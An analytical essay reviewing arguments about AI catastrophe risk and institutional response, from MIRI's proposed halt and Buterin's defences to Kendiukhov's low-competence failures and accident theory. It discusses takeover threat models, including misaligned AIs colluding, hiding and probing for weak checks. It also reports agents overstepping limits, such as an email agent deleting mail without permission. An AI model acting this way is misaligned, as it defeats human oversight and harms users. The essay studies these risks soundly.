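People might panic and ban a good deal of AI development. Bensinger thought in 2023 that a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or twenty with amazing luck, but that neither delay would change his forecast much. If superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect catastrophe, because someone would still have to align it and decide how to use it. He was willing to bet against a miraculous solution because so many attempts at alignment had failed.

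But whether people would waste those twenty years depends partly on institutions. In *The Problem*, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify a solution that works. Few experts can tell a safe proposal from a lethal one, and whoever set up the programme would have to find them among many people with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. MIRI calls this an organisational and bureaucratic problem as well as a technical one. The postponement argument therefore assumes an institution that wants to solve alignment but cannot recognise good work, and an institution with better judgement would gain more from the twenty years.

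MIRI now asks institutions to do much more than panic. *The Problem* says governments can avert catastrophe if they respond aggressively enough, and it proposes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, governments would build an "off switch" by tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown and how. Bensinger concedes this is "a large ask", but says action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

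According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the organisation has been making the case for a global halt to policymakers and the public since it changed strategy in 2024. It has also published an article asking the US government to lead such a halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025) describes this campaign as a bet that the public might rise up against AI if someone made the case bluntly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, Yudkowsky wished a "Happy Coxon Day" to everyone who would one day celebrate it. L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) took this to mean that there is still time to change course.

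MIRI's governance researchers have drafted a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit some research, and verify that countries comply (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI's *Summary* of the articles says that states could impose sanctions on a country that went ahead with AI development the treaty forbids, and could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against its facilities if nothing else worked. Scher and his co-authors believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries put it into effect today, but that further progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

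MIRI's call for a halt is consistent with Bensinger's 2023 argument. He was discussing a ban that ends with the problem unsolved, whereas MIRI wants a halt that lasts at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence safely, which could take several generations of researchers. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), similarly dismisses the "pacing" of AI that several company heads have proposed, arguing that reaching superintelligence later does nothing to remove the threat.

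But the halt would need competent institutions for decades. Governments would have to keep inspecting and enforcing, and somebody would have to judge correctly when it was safe to end the halt. Critics of the treaty say it lacks an exit plan. A LessWrong commenter on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* replies that the treaty would set up an international body that could change the rules. So MIRI regards institutions as indispensable before someone builds superintelligence and nearly useless afterward.

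### Moskovitz and Schubert object

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, told Bensinger in 2023 that MIRI's argument seemed almost more about sociology than computer science. As he understood it, MIRI was saying that people won't react until it is too late, won't give up rewards to reduce a risk, and won't coordinate, and that the government is feckless. He thought this was a big part of why MIRI seems overconfident, since few people believe sociology can predict such things. He also counted the deployment problem as part of society's response, because it depends on competition between companies, regulation, safety testing and whether developers publish their models.

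Bensinger granted some of this. He said that two people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might also disagree about whether a careful project had eight months or twelve to act. Even the difficulty of alignment depends partly on society. If ordinary people would destroy the world when handed a dangerous AI, the first safe AI has to do something drastic to prevent that, and a system able to do so is harder to align. But he thought the claims about society that all this rests on were weak.

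Yudkowsky has sometimes made stronger claims. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from April Fool's Day 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". Taken at face value, this is a prediction about how much effort people will make, the sort of claim Moskovitz had in mind.

Stefan Schubert, who coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee, raised a different objection. Bensinger had published ten reasons for expecting ruin, and nine of them were about AI. Schubert thought that was reasonable in a warning, which is meant to provoke a response, but not in an all-things-considered forecast. He suggested that many people would find this argument persuasive:

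1. Whether AI brings doom depends on how society responds.
2. How society will respond is uncertain.
3. Therefore doom is uncertain, and its probability is not very high.

Bensinger agreed that there was a tension. Uncertainty about society was one of the largest reasons he had any hope. But he thought the miracle required was very large. If a task is hard enough, and different enough from anything civilisation has done before, one can be fairly sure it will fail without having any idea how events will unfold.

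He also thought that people know more about coordination than about alignment, because we have a vast record of how nations behave, whereas somebody might think of a brilliant alignment method tomorrow. He said that a world that adapted well to large and unusual dangers would have started early and left plenty of margin for error, so we would already have seen signs of it.

### Schubert's argument in numbers

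Suppose, purely for illustration, that society may make an ordinary or an extraordinary response. The risk of catastrophe is 95% after an ordinary response, which is 90% likely, and 20% after an extraordinary one, which is 10% likely. The total risk is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%

Both of Schubert's premises hold here, since the response makes a huge difference and nobody knows what it will be. Doom is also uncertain, but its probability is still high. Changing the inputs shows when the uncertainty would matter more.

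| Invented case | Risk after ordinary response | Risk after extraordinary response | Chance of extraordinary response | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 20% | 10% | 87.5% |
| An extraordinary response removes all risk | 95% | 0% | 10% | 85.5% |
| An extraordinary response is as likely as not | 95% | 20% | 50% | 57.5% |
| It is as likely as not, but mostly buys time | 95% | 85% | 50% | 90% |
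| Ordinary efforts work half the time | 50% | 20% | 10% | 47% |

Making the extraordinary response more effective barely lowers the total risk while that response remains so unlikely. To lower the total from its starting point to 50%, either the chance of an extraordinary response would have to rise from 10% to 60%, or the risk after an ordinary one would have to fall from 95% to about 53%. The fourth case represents Bensinger's point about postponement. If even an impressive response mostly delays the problem, it does not matter much whether people make it.

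The evidence is mixed on how likely an extraordinary response is. Miotti reports that a British MP introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and that two American legislators announced another. Introducing a bill is a long way from passing one, and further still from a worldwide ban. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of the security firm Gladstone AI, tell Shapira they think a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it, but they expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI incident that kills people.

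The risk that remains after an ordinary institutional response depends mostly on how hard alignment is technically. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky thinks aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly turn out to be easy, but could equally be fiendishly hard. If alignment is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones before anyone builds a superintelligence, and fairly ordinary institutions might be good enough.

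Bensinger is therefore right that the most influential number in this calculation is largely about AI, but a confident forecast also needs a claim about people, as Moskovitz argues. With the same two conditional risks, a total above 90% requires being more than 93% sure that there will be no extraordinary response, which is a considerably stronger claim than that one company in fifty will be careless.

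MIRI does not make that claim in its published estimate. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at over 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", so the figure corresponds to the 95% in the example, not the total. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also conditional. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, says that a weaker version of the book's claim is now mainstream among AI researchers, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more if companies rush. Someone who starts from 10% needs an extraordinary response much less than someone who starts from 95%.

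### Buterin's objection that the defences stand still

The 95% also depends on how easily a misaligned AI could win. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the scenario makes this too easy, because its leading AI rapidly gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In its race ending, the AI kills nearly everyone with a disease, which Buterin thinks would be far harder in a world with such medicine.

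On biology, he points to better air filtering, tests that detect an infection within hours, monitoring that can spot unknown viruses, and stronger immunity. He roughly guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, early warning threefold, and a simple boost to immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and filters in buildings.

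Buterin thinks defences against a biological attack need only make it likely to fail in part, because an AI that already has a powerful position might then decide not to risk attacking. This is the deterrence that Carlsmith includes in his calculation. Buterin does not expect people to come through a biological war unharmed.

These defences would fail if the attacking AI also controlled the police and the army, could hack every defence at once, or could persuade people that they had nothing to fear. Buterin thinks the first condition depends on whether governments hand security to a single supplier over the next few years or keep it local and varied.

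He thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour the defender. At first, an attacker with a superintelligent tool for finding flaws would find many of them, but software developers with similar tools could find the flaws before release. His evidence for the trend is weak, since it comes from a survey of error rates that he had an AI research tool compile, and he admits to being more optimistic than most experts. He argues more convincingly from the scenario's own assumptions that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code for critical systems, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* supposes.

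He proposes defending people against persuasion with more varied sources of information and a personal AI that works for its user and runs on the user's own machine. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly weaker AI to help analyse what it says. Equipping everyone would take a long time, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and engineers who make the important decisions.

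So Buterin thinks the gap between the leading AI and everyone else depends partly on policy. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he warns against helping one well-meaning company or country win the race, since nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

### The replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that the race ending has no trustworthy second-best AI, because nobody in it learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb or crush most of their competitors. Nearly all new medicine would then come from the misaligned systems, which can cure cancer while neglecting whatever would stop a takeover.

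The researcher Tom Davidson thought people might notice the neglect. They could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas for defence, ask human experts for another fifty, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to action. He said that outside experts could easily list reforms OpenAI should make to prevent a concentration of power, and that OpenAI is not making them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intent. Davidson conceded that the fictional company probably wouldn't make the effort. By this point they were no longer arguing about what a superintelligence can do, but about how people would interpret ambiguous evidence.

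Yudkowsky replied before he had read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI always keeps ahead of destructive AI, nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. This is a fair objection to Buterin, who shows that defences are possible but says less about who will pay for them in time. But the objection relies on people failing to prepare, so it gives some support to Moskovitz's reading of MIRI.

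Other commenters doubted that rival AIs would help. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might share faults. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson suggested that people could offer one of them a better deal for informing on the others, and could use the courts to make the promise credible. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once it no longer needed them.

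Finnveden liked the idea of making offers but doubted that people would offer enough. He said his estimate of the risk would fall by significantly more than half if he expected people to act rationally and competently. He thinks human conduct greatly affects the risk, even though he expects superhuman AI to be very hard to contain.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that building up a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he argued that a country could resist a first strike and still lose the war that followed. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers but lose to an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

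### How large and how sudden an advantage

Buterin and Kokotajlo differ most over how far ahead the leading AI would be and how quickly it would get there. Kokotajlo thinks even a six-month lead would probably be too much for an aligned rival to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects careful alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because taking over and building physical defences would both take years.

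The value of a six-month lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI only doubles the speed, six months equal one year of work at the old pace. At the 50-fold speed that *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 in September 2027, they equal 25 years. Work on factories, air filters and armies would speed up far less.

The physicist Shahin Kaveh takes the argument about physical limits furthest in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects to treating the world as a chessboard, on which the better player always wins. He says that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed. MIRI would answer that an AI can work on a very small scale and stay hidden until it is ready, though neither side can test its claim on a real superintelligence.

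Evidence from 2026 tells us more about how fast AI is improving than about how large its final advantage would be. Buterin wrote in July 2025 that the length of task AI can complete on its own had been doubling roughly every seven months, and that his arguments are stronger if progress is slower. METR, the research organisation that produced that measurement, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days. It has since corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, and in May it said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. AI has therefore improved faster than Buterin assumed, which favours Kokotajlo and MIRI but does not show that there will be a sudden leap.

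In computer security, attackers gained a lot very quickly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This fits Buterin's warning that attackers have the better tools in the early period.

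But Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release and started Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. This was an effort to build defences before a disaster, which Yudkowsky had said does not usually happen, though it may not have been enough.

Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported hacking incidents involving AI, so no single company had all the dangerous systems. Rivals being this close together gives some support to Buterin's view. The incidents also support Demski's worry, since none of these developers had reliably safe systems.

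The security expert Zack Korman expects such failures to give people plenty of chances to stop. In Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* (2026), Korman says humanity could easily defeat a "country of Einsteins" in a datacentre. Shapira, the host, replies that a billion such minds at ten times human speed could take over the world, and that he cannot see who at the AI companies has a button to stop them. Korman is thinking of AI not far above the best humans, while Shapira expects the gap to keep growing.

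That gap could widen suddenly if AI takes over AI research. Coxon has said that this could increase the danger dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, and that some people in the field think the change could come within six months. These are forecasts by worried insiders. If the first company to automate its research gains decades of progress on its rivals within months, Buterin's second-best AI will be little help. If the rivals keep up, and at least one of them has an AI that people can trust, there may be time to build the defences he describes.

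## The view that careless institutions make even modest AI dangerous

Korman's confidence depends on AI staying close to human ability. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* questions whether people would be safe even then. Kendiukhov argues that takeover stories usually pit a brilliant AI against fairly competent people, and so neglect whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that handles new technology badly. He doesn't claim that this is the most likely way to fail, and he still expects superintelligence to be deadly if people survive long enough to build it.

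Paul Christiano says at the start of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that society handles AI more competently in the story than he expects it to in reality, although alignment is also somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects. He guesses that the story falls around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these measures.

Kendiukhov takes two concerns from the alignment researcher John Wentworth and adds his own. Wentworth's are that an early powerful AI might scheme against its developers, or that it might produce "slop", meaning safety research that wrongly persuades people they can handle a stronger AI. Kendiukhov's concern is an AI only slightly better than human experts, with aims that anyone can recognise as bad, which a careless society might fail to catch even though a competent one would.

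### How a modest AI could get through

In Kendiukhov's main example, such an AI works with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The research is slow and takes many experiments, and some of it appears on public blogs and forums. The people who worry about it have no power to stop it, and those who do are busy with other things or believe interested parties who tell them the concern is overblown.

Ordinary institutional failures could make even a modest AI dangerous. Employees may catch an AI manipulating its users, acquiring resources on its own or even causing deaths, and their superiors may dismiss the report as alarmism or treat it as a personnel matter or a threat to the company's reputation. The danger then continues, and other employees learn that they will suffer for raising an alarm.

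A company may also leave out a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs, even if the technique might prevent a catastrophe. The company pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. If a system costs $1 billion a year to run, a manager has to justify spending $20 million a year to prevent an accident that nobody can prove would have happened.

Careful developers can fail for reasons outside their control. A minister who wants a system running by the third quarter may order a laboratory to cut short its alignment tests. Technical secrets may leak to a group with no safety culture, which undoes the original developer's caution and increases the number of organisations that could make the fatal mistake. Kendiukhov also worries about developers who act as if "scalable oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise stronger AI, will keep working more or less indefinitely.

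An example with invented numbers shows how careless institutions can make a weak AI more dangerous. Suppose a dangerous biological project has to get past three checks: the AI developer's monitoring, a supplier that screens orders for genetic material, and the police. If each check stops 90% of the projects that reach it, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each stops only half, one in eight gets past, which is 125 times as many with the same AI.

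### What the company blunders show

The original accounts confirm that most of the company mishaps in Kendiukhov's collection happened, but they contain details that change what the mishaps show.

OpenAI researchers reported the reversed reward themselves in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a research model to continue passages from books in a happier tone. The bug also reversed a penalty that keeps a model's writing close to normal language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is harmless and easy to spot, but with both reversed, the model wrote fluent text optimized for the lowest possible ratings. The paid raters could not halt the run. The researchers suggested letting any rater do so, as Toyota lets workers stop a production line by pulling an "Andon cord".

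So the team had left an automated process running with nobody in charge of it, and an easy remedy existed. The episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would supervise a system it knew to be dangerous. The experiment was small and took place in 2019, and the team published its mistake along with a way to prevent it.

The bad advice from Meta's internal agent had more serious results. Kendiukhov says the agent posted its answer "publicly", but The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that the forum was internal. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the post was labeled as AI-written and that company and user data were exposed for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

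Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and, in a statement quoted by Futurism's *Panic Stations*, suggested that the engineer who followed its advice should have known better or made other checks. That is a weak defence, because a company that gives its staff AI agents has to expect some employees to trust bad advice. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee also told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse. Still, Meta noticed the exposure, ended it the same day and wrote an incident report. That response was reasonably good, so despite its poor prevention, Meta is a doubtful example of an institution that ignores warnings.

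Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI is harder to judge because the two sides contradict each other. In the interview quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says he wrote his security memo some weeks before the major incident, and that most of the colleagues and leaders who saw it called it helpful. He got into trouble when he sent it to board members after the incident. He says OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him, though the immediate cause was a document he had shared with outside researchers.

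OpenAI's spokesperson denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his departure. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star, cites two anonymous sources who say that a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum in early 2023. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. According to CryptoSlate, OpenAI says it dealt with that breach and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined, so he and the company may be describing different incidents. The reports establish that OpenAI kept a theft of its secrets from the authorities, but not that it punished Aschenbrenner for warning about one.

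The runaway email agent belonged to Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had told it to confirm before acting, and that it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her real one. By her account in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction during "context compaction", when software shortens the record of a long session so that the AI can keep working. This was one person's experiment with her own mail, so we can't judge Meta's procedures by it. But an expert treated success on a small test as evidence about a larger task, and any developer could make the same mistake with a more dangerous system.

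Many of the remedies take little effort, such as having someone on duty during a training run or keeping safety instructions where a memory-saving feature can't delete them. Kendiukhov expects studying low-competence failures to help find easy improvements like these, among other benefits. A commenter on his essay said that people who take incompetence seriously usually want to pause AI, and that hardly anyone looks for other safeguards.

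### When small faults combine

In both the OpenAI bug and Yue's lost instruction, parts of a system that seemed unrelated affected each other in a way nobody had foreseen. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a system with "complex interactions", faults in separate parts can combine in ways that operators can't see or understand at the time. In a "tightly coupled" system, one step follows another so quickly, with so little slack, that people can't stop a fault from spreading. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

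His leading example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut, probably after a test two days earlier, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open when it should have closed within seconds. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

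Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut them back because an instrument suggested that the system had too much water, and they had been trained to fear overfilling it. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. By the time someone new to the problem suggested shutting off the leaking line, the core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. The containment building held, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident expected little or no harm to public health.

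In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The plant escaped serious damage partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo saying that the same mistake could be very serious elsewhere and urging the company to give operators clear instructions. When the accident happened at Three Mile Island thirteen months later, the operators there had still received no new instructions.

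The commission thought the fundamental problems lay with people, including how the company trained its operators and how the government regulated the company. This is close to Kendiukhov's view, since better institutions would have acted on the memo. Perrow thought reforms could help only so much. Operators who face a strange combination of faults need freedom to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled plant they must also follow central rules at once. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

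### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in Berkeley spent time with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear power station and aboard US Navy aircraft carriers to study organisations that run complex, dangerous operations with remarkably few disasters. On a carrier's deck, aircraft take off and land within a few metres of fuel, weapons and young sailors who may have been aboard for only a few months. They found that the crew trained constantly, reported mistakes and watched one another's work. In busy periods, decisions moved from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if something looked wrong. OpenAI's researchers later wanted to give their raters much the same power.

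These findings count against the idea that careless institutions are inevitable. But a carrier crew repeats the same tasks thousands of times and finds out within seconds whether a landing went well, whereas AI developers change their systems every few months, and a fault may stay hidden for a long time. Developers can adopt the right to stop the work more easily than they can gain decades of practice.

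The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the archives, although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, a record that seemed to favor the Berkeley researchers. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

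In this case, a safety measure created the danger. Sagan also concluded that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the armed forces from learning from such episodes, and he judged Perrow's theory the better guide. La Porte replied that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley group, which had described how some organisations work and had never promised that careful management could rule out accidents. The record fits both readings to some extent, because the safeguards failed repeatedly but somebody always caught the failure before a weapon exploded.

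Accident research also gives reason to revise the estimate that one in 1,000 dangerous projects would get past all three checks, which assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a single cause, such as an order to hurry or a flaw shared by AI systems that all three use, disables every check at once. About 2.1% of dangerous projects would then get through, 21 times as many as before, even though each check would look nearly as good as before when tested alone. Even this estimate may be too low for AI, because a misaligned AI, unlike a stuck valve, might search for exactly the combination of faults that lets it through.

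However, most accidents stay local. The accident at Three Mile Island ruined one reactor, and the damage stopped at the containment building. A careless mistake with a modest AI could threaten everyone only if the harm spread by itself, as a pathogen or self-copying software can, or if the same mistake occurred in many places at once.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Faults can also combine across a whole society. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) lists ways the arrival of human-level AI could end very badly, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries. The last item on the list is the "hot mess", in which many factors together lead to disaster and nobody can point to a single cause. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI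 but writes for himself, guesses that if things do go badly, this is how it will happen.

He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. Structural tensions had built up, and one event set them off. He expects AI to bring radical economic, social and political change quickly, so several problems, none catastrophic alone, could together make the world unstable. Safety incidents could spread fear, while job losses and disinformation reduced trust. Nuclear powers might even be tempted to use their weapons before AI made defences against them too good.

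Barak sketches one way this could unfold. People blame AI for job losses, and their opposition slows the building of datacentres. Computing power becomes scarce and companies keep it for their richest customers, which worsens inequality. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, so the best AI is used only inside the laboratories and for national security. China hears rumours about these systems and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

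The American government in this story is confused in a way Kendiukhov says little about. It notices the attack and acts fast, but its remedy hides AI development from public view and frightens a rival. Barak thinks failures can go unnoticed more easily in closed settings than in products that millions of people use. Sagan's evidence on secrecy gives this some support. But Barak's employer has a commercial interest in wide access to its models, and wide access would not have prevented the terrorist attack in his example.

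Barak ranks the hot mess first partly because he doubts the alternatives. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, though he is less sure about biology. He thinks a democratic government would have to respond if most voters suffered economically. He also believes that today's models fail by misunderstanding a task or going about it wrongly, and do not secretly pursue unrelated aims. As long as that holds, developers can use several AI monitors to check one another, because the monitors won't conspire.

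This makes the ranking reasonable but not very informative. Barak calls the hot mess a catch-all category, and a category that includes every mixture of causes will easily look more likely than any single cause. His example ends with a war between governments, which would not be an AI takeover unless AI systems gained control during the war or afterwards. The example is relevant to takeover mainly because divided and frightened governments would be worse at stopping a misaligned AI. Overall, Barak thinks the transition will more likely than not go well.

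### Survivors and second chances

A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay made the main objection to the low-competence view, arguing that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely if AI never becomes superintelligent. AI research also depends on chip factories, laboratories, the internet and much else, so a clumsy AI would probably do enough damage to stop AI development long before it could kill everyone, and plenty of people would survive.

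The commenter imagines AI systems that are good at hacking and fraud but bad at maintaining secure code. Fake papers swamp the scientific literature, hidden flaws spread through the software that AI researchers use, and there are rumours of errors in the latest chip designs. People go back to paper and ink. Large-scale AI development more or less ends because nobody can trust the tools it needs. This would be a terrible loss, but people would still be in control.

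Kendiukhov replied that he is pessimistic about both the institutions and the technology. He expects people to meet fairly easy institutional problems before they reach the hard technical ones, and to fail to solve even those. Another commenter suggested that a clumsy AI might be only the first stage, followed by less incompetent systems and growing chaos until one system was barely able to take over. For this to happen, the damage would have to be small enough for AI development to continue, and people would have to learn too little from it to become careful.

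An AI that could plan would also have a reason not to wreck the factories that make its chips. It could keep people alive and working while it gained control of the institutions that direct them, which would still be a takeover. But an AI with the patience and political skill to do this would have more than modest abilities. The objection is stronger against an AI that does damage without much foresight than against one that knows it depends on people.

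Some participants in the discussion hoped for a near miss that hurts people badly enough to make organisations careful. Two things would have to happen for this to help. A serious warning would have to come before an AI capable of catastrophe, and people would have to make lasting changes because of it. If the risk would be *r* without any correction, and a successful correction removed it entirely, then

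remaining risk = *r* × (1 − *w* × *c*)

where *w* is the chance of such a warning and *c* is the chance of lasting change if it comes. Take an invented *r* of 30% and a *w* of 90%. If institutions change in only one case out of five, the remaining risk is 24.6%. If they change in four out of five, it is 8.4%. People who agree that a clumsy AI will cause plenty of alarming accidents can therefore still disagree about the danger by a factor of three.

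Three Mile Island supports both sides. A near miss and the engineer's warning in 1978 changed nothing, but after the accident ruined a reactor, the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and regulators demanded better training and control rooms. Barak similarly contrasts the quick response to Covid-19 with the slow one to climate change, and he fears that AI, like climate change, could be gradual and politically contested until that suddenly changes.

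Evidence about whether failures recur would do most to settle the matter. Kendiukhov's pessimism gains support if a developer fixes one agent that ignores a stop command and the next agent does the same thing, while the objection gains support if such failures become rarer as agents do more work. Collections of press reports can't show this, because they don't record how many agents ran without trouble. Companies would have to publish how often their systems run and fail, and what they changed after failures. Their conduct after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 is a better test than the blunders Kendiukhov collected, because the harm reached other organisations and no one could dismiss it as one employee's mistake.

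It would also help to know how long AI could keep running without people. If datacentres would fail within months once human technicians and chip suppliers stopped work, an AI that caused general collapse would soon disable itself. Highly automated power stations, repair work and chip production would remove much of that protection. Realistic exercises could test whether institutions would stop a moderately capable AI. Testers could give it a harmless imitation of a dangerous project and record how far it got and which company, supplier or official, if any, stopped it.

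## The view that people usually act once they see a danger

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that predictions of disaster tend to underestimate what people will do to prevent it. He called this error sleepwalk bias, because such predictions picture people sleepwalking into disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert a revolution, and others have predicted that the world would run out of resources. Schubert thinks that in most such cases there could have been a catastrophe if people had not worked hard and cleverly to stop it, but that people often do so under pressure.

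He suggests two main causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Someone who knows how fast a harm is growing can project it forward in a minute, but has to think about voters, engineers and lawyers to predict when the trend will change. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so a reasonable one looks far too gloomy when someone reads it as a prediction.

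Schubert thinks the bias is a "pro tanto" reason to worry somewhat less, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. When a commenter quoted a "law" by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way around a slow disaster it can see coming, Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker. People who study extinction risks may share the common bias, or they may have thought about the subject long enough to overcome it, or even to overcorrect. He also thought it would be dangerous to relax because of this argument, given how few people were working on such risks.

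### When people do sleepwalk

Readers answered with disasters that people had failed to prevent, such as the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert then listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
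- They can observe it, but it is not prominent enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns.
- Conflict gets in the way, or everyone hopes that somebody else will make the effort.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

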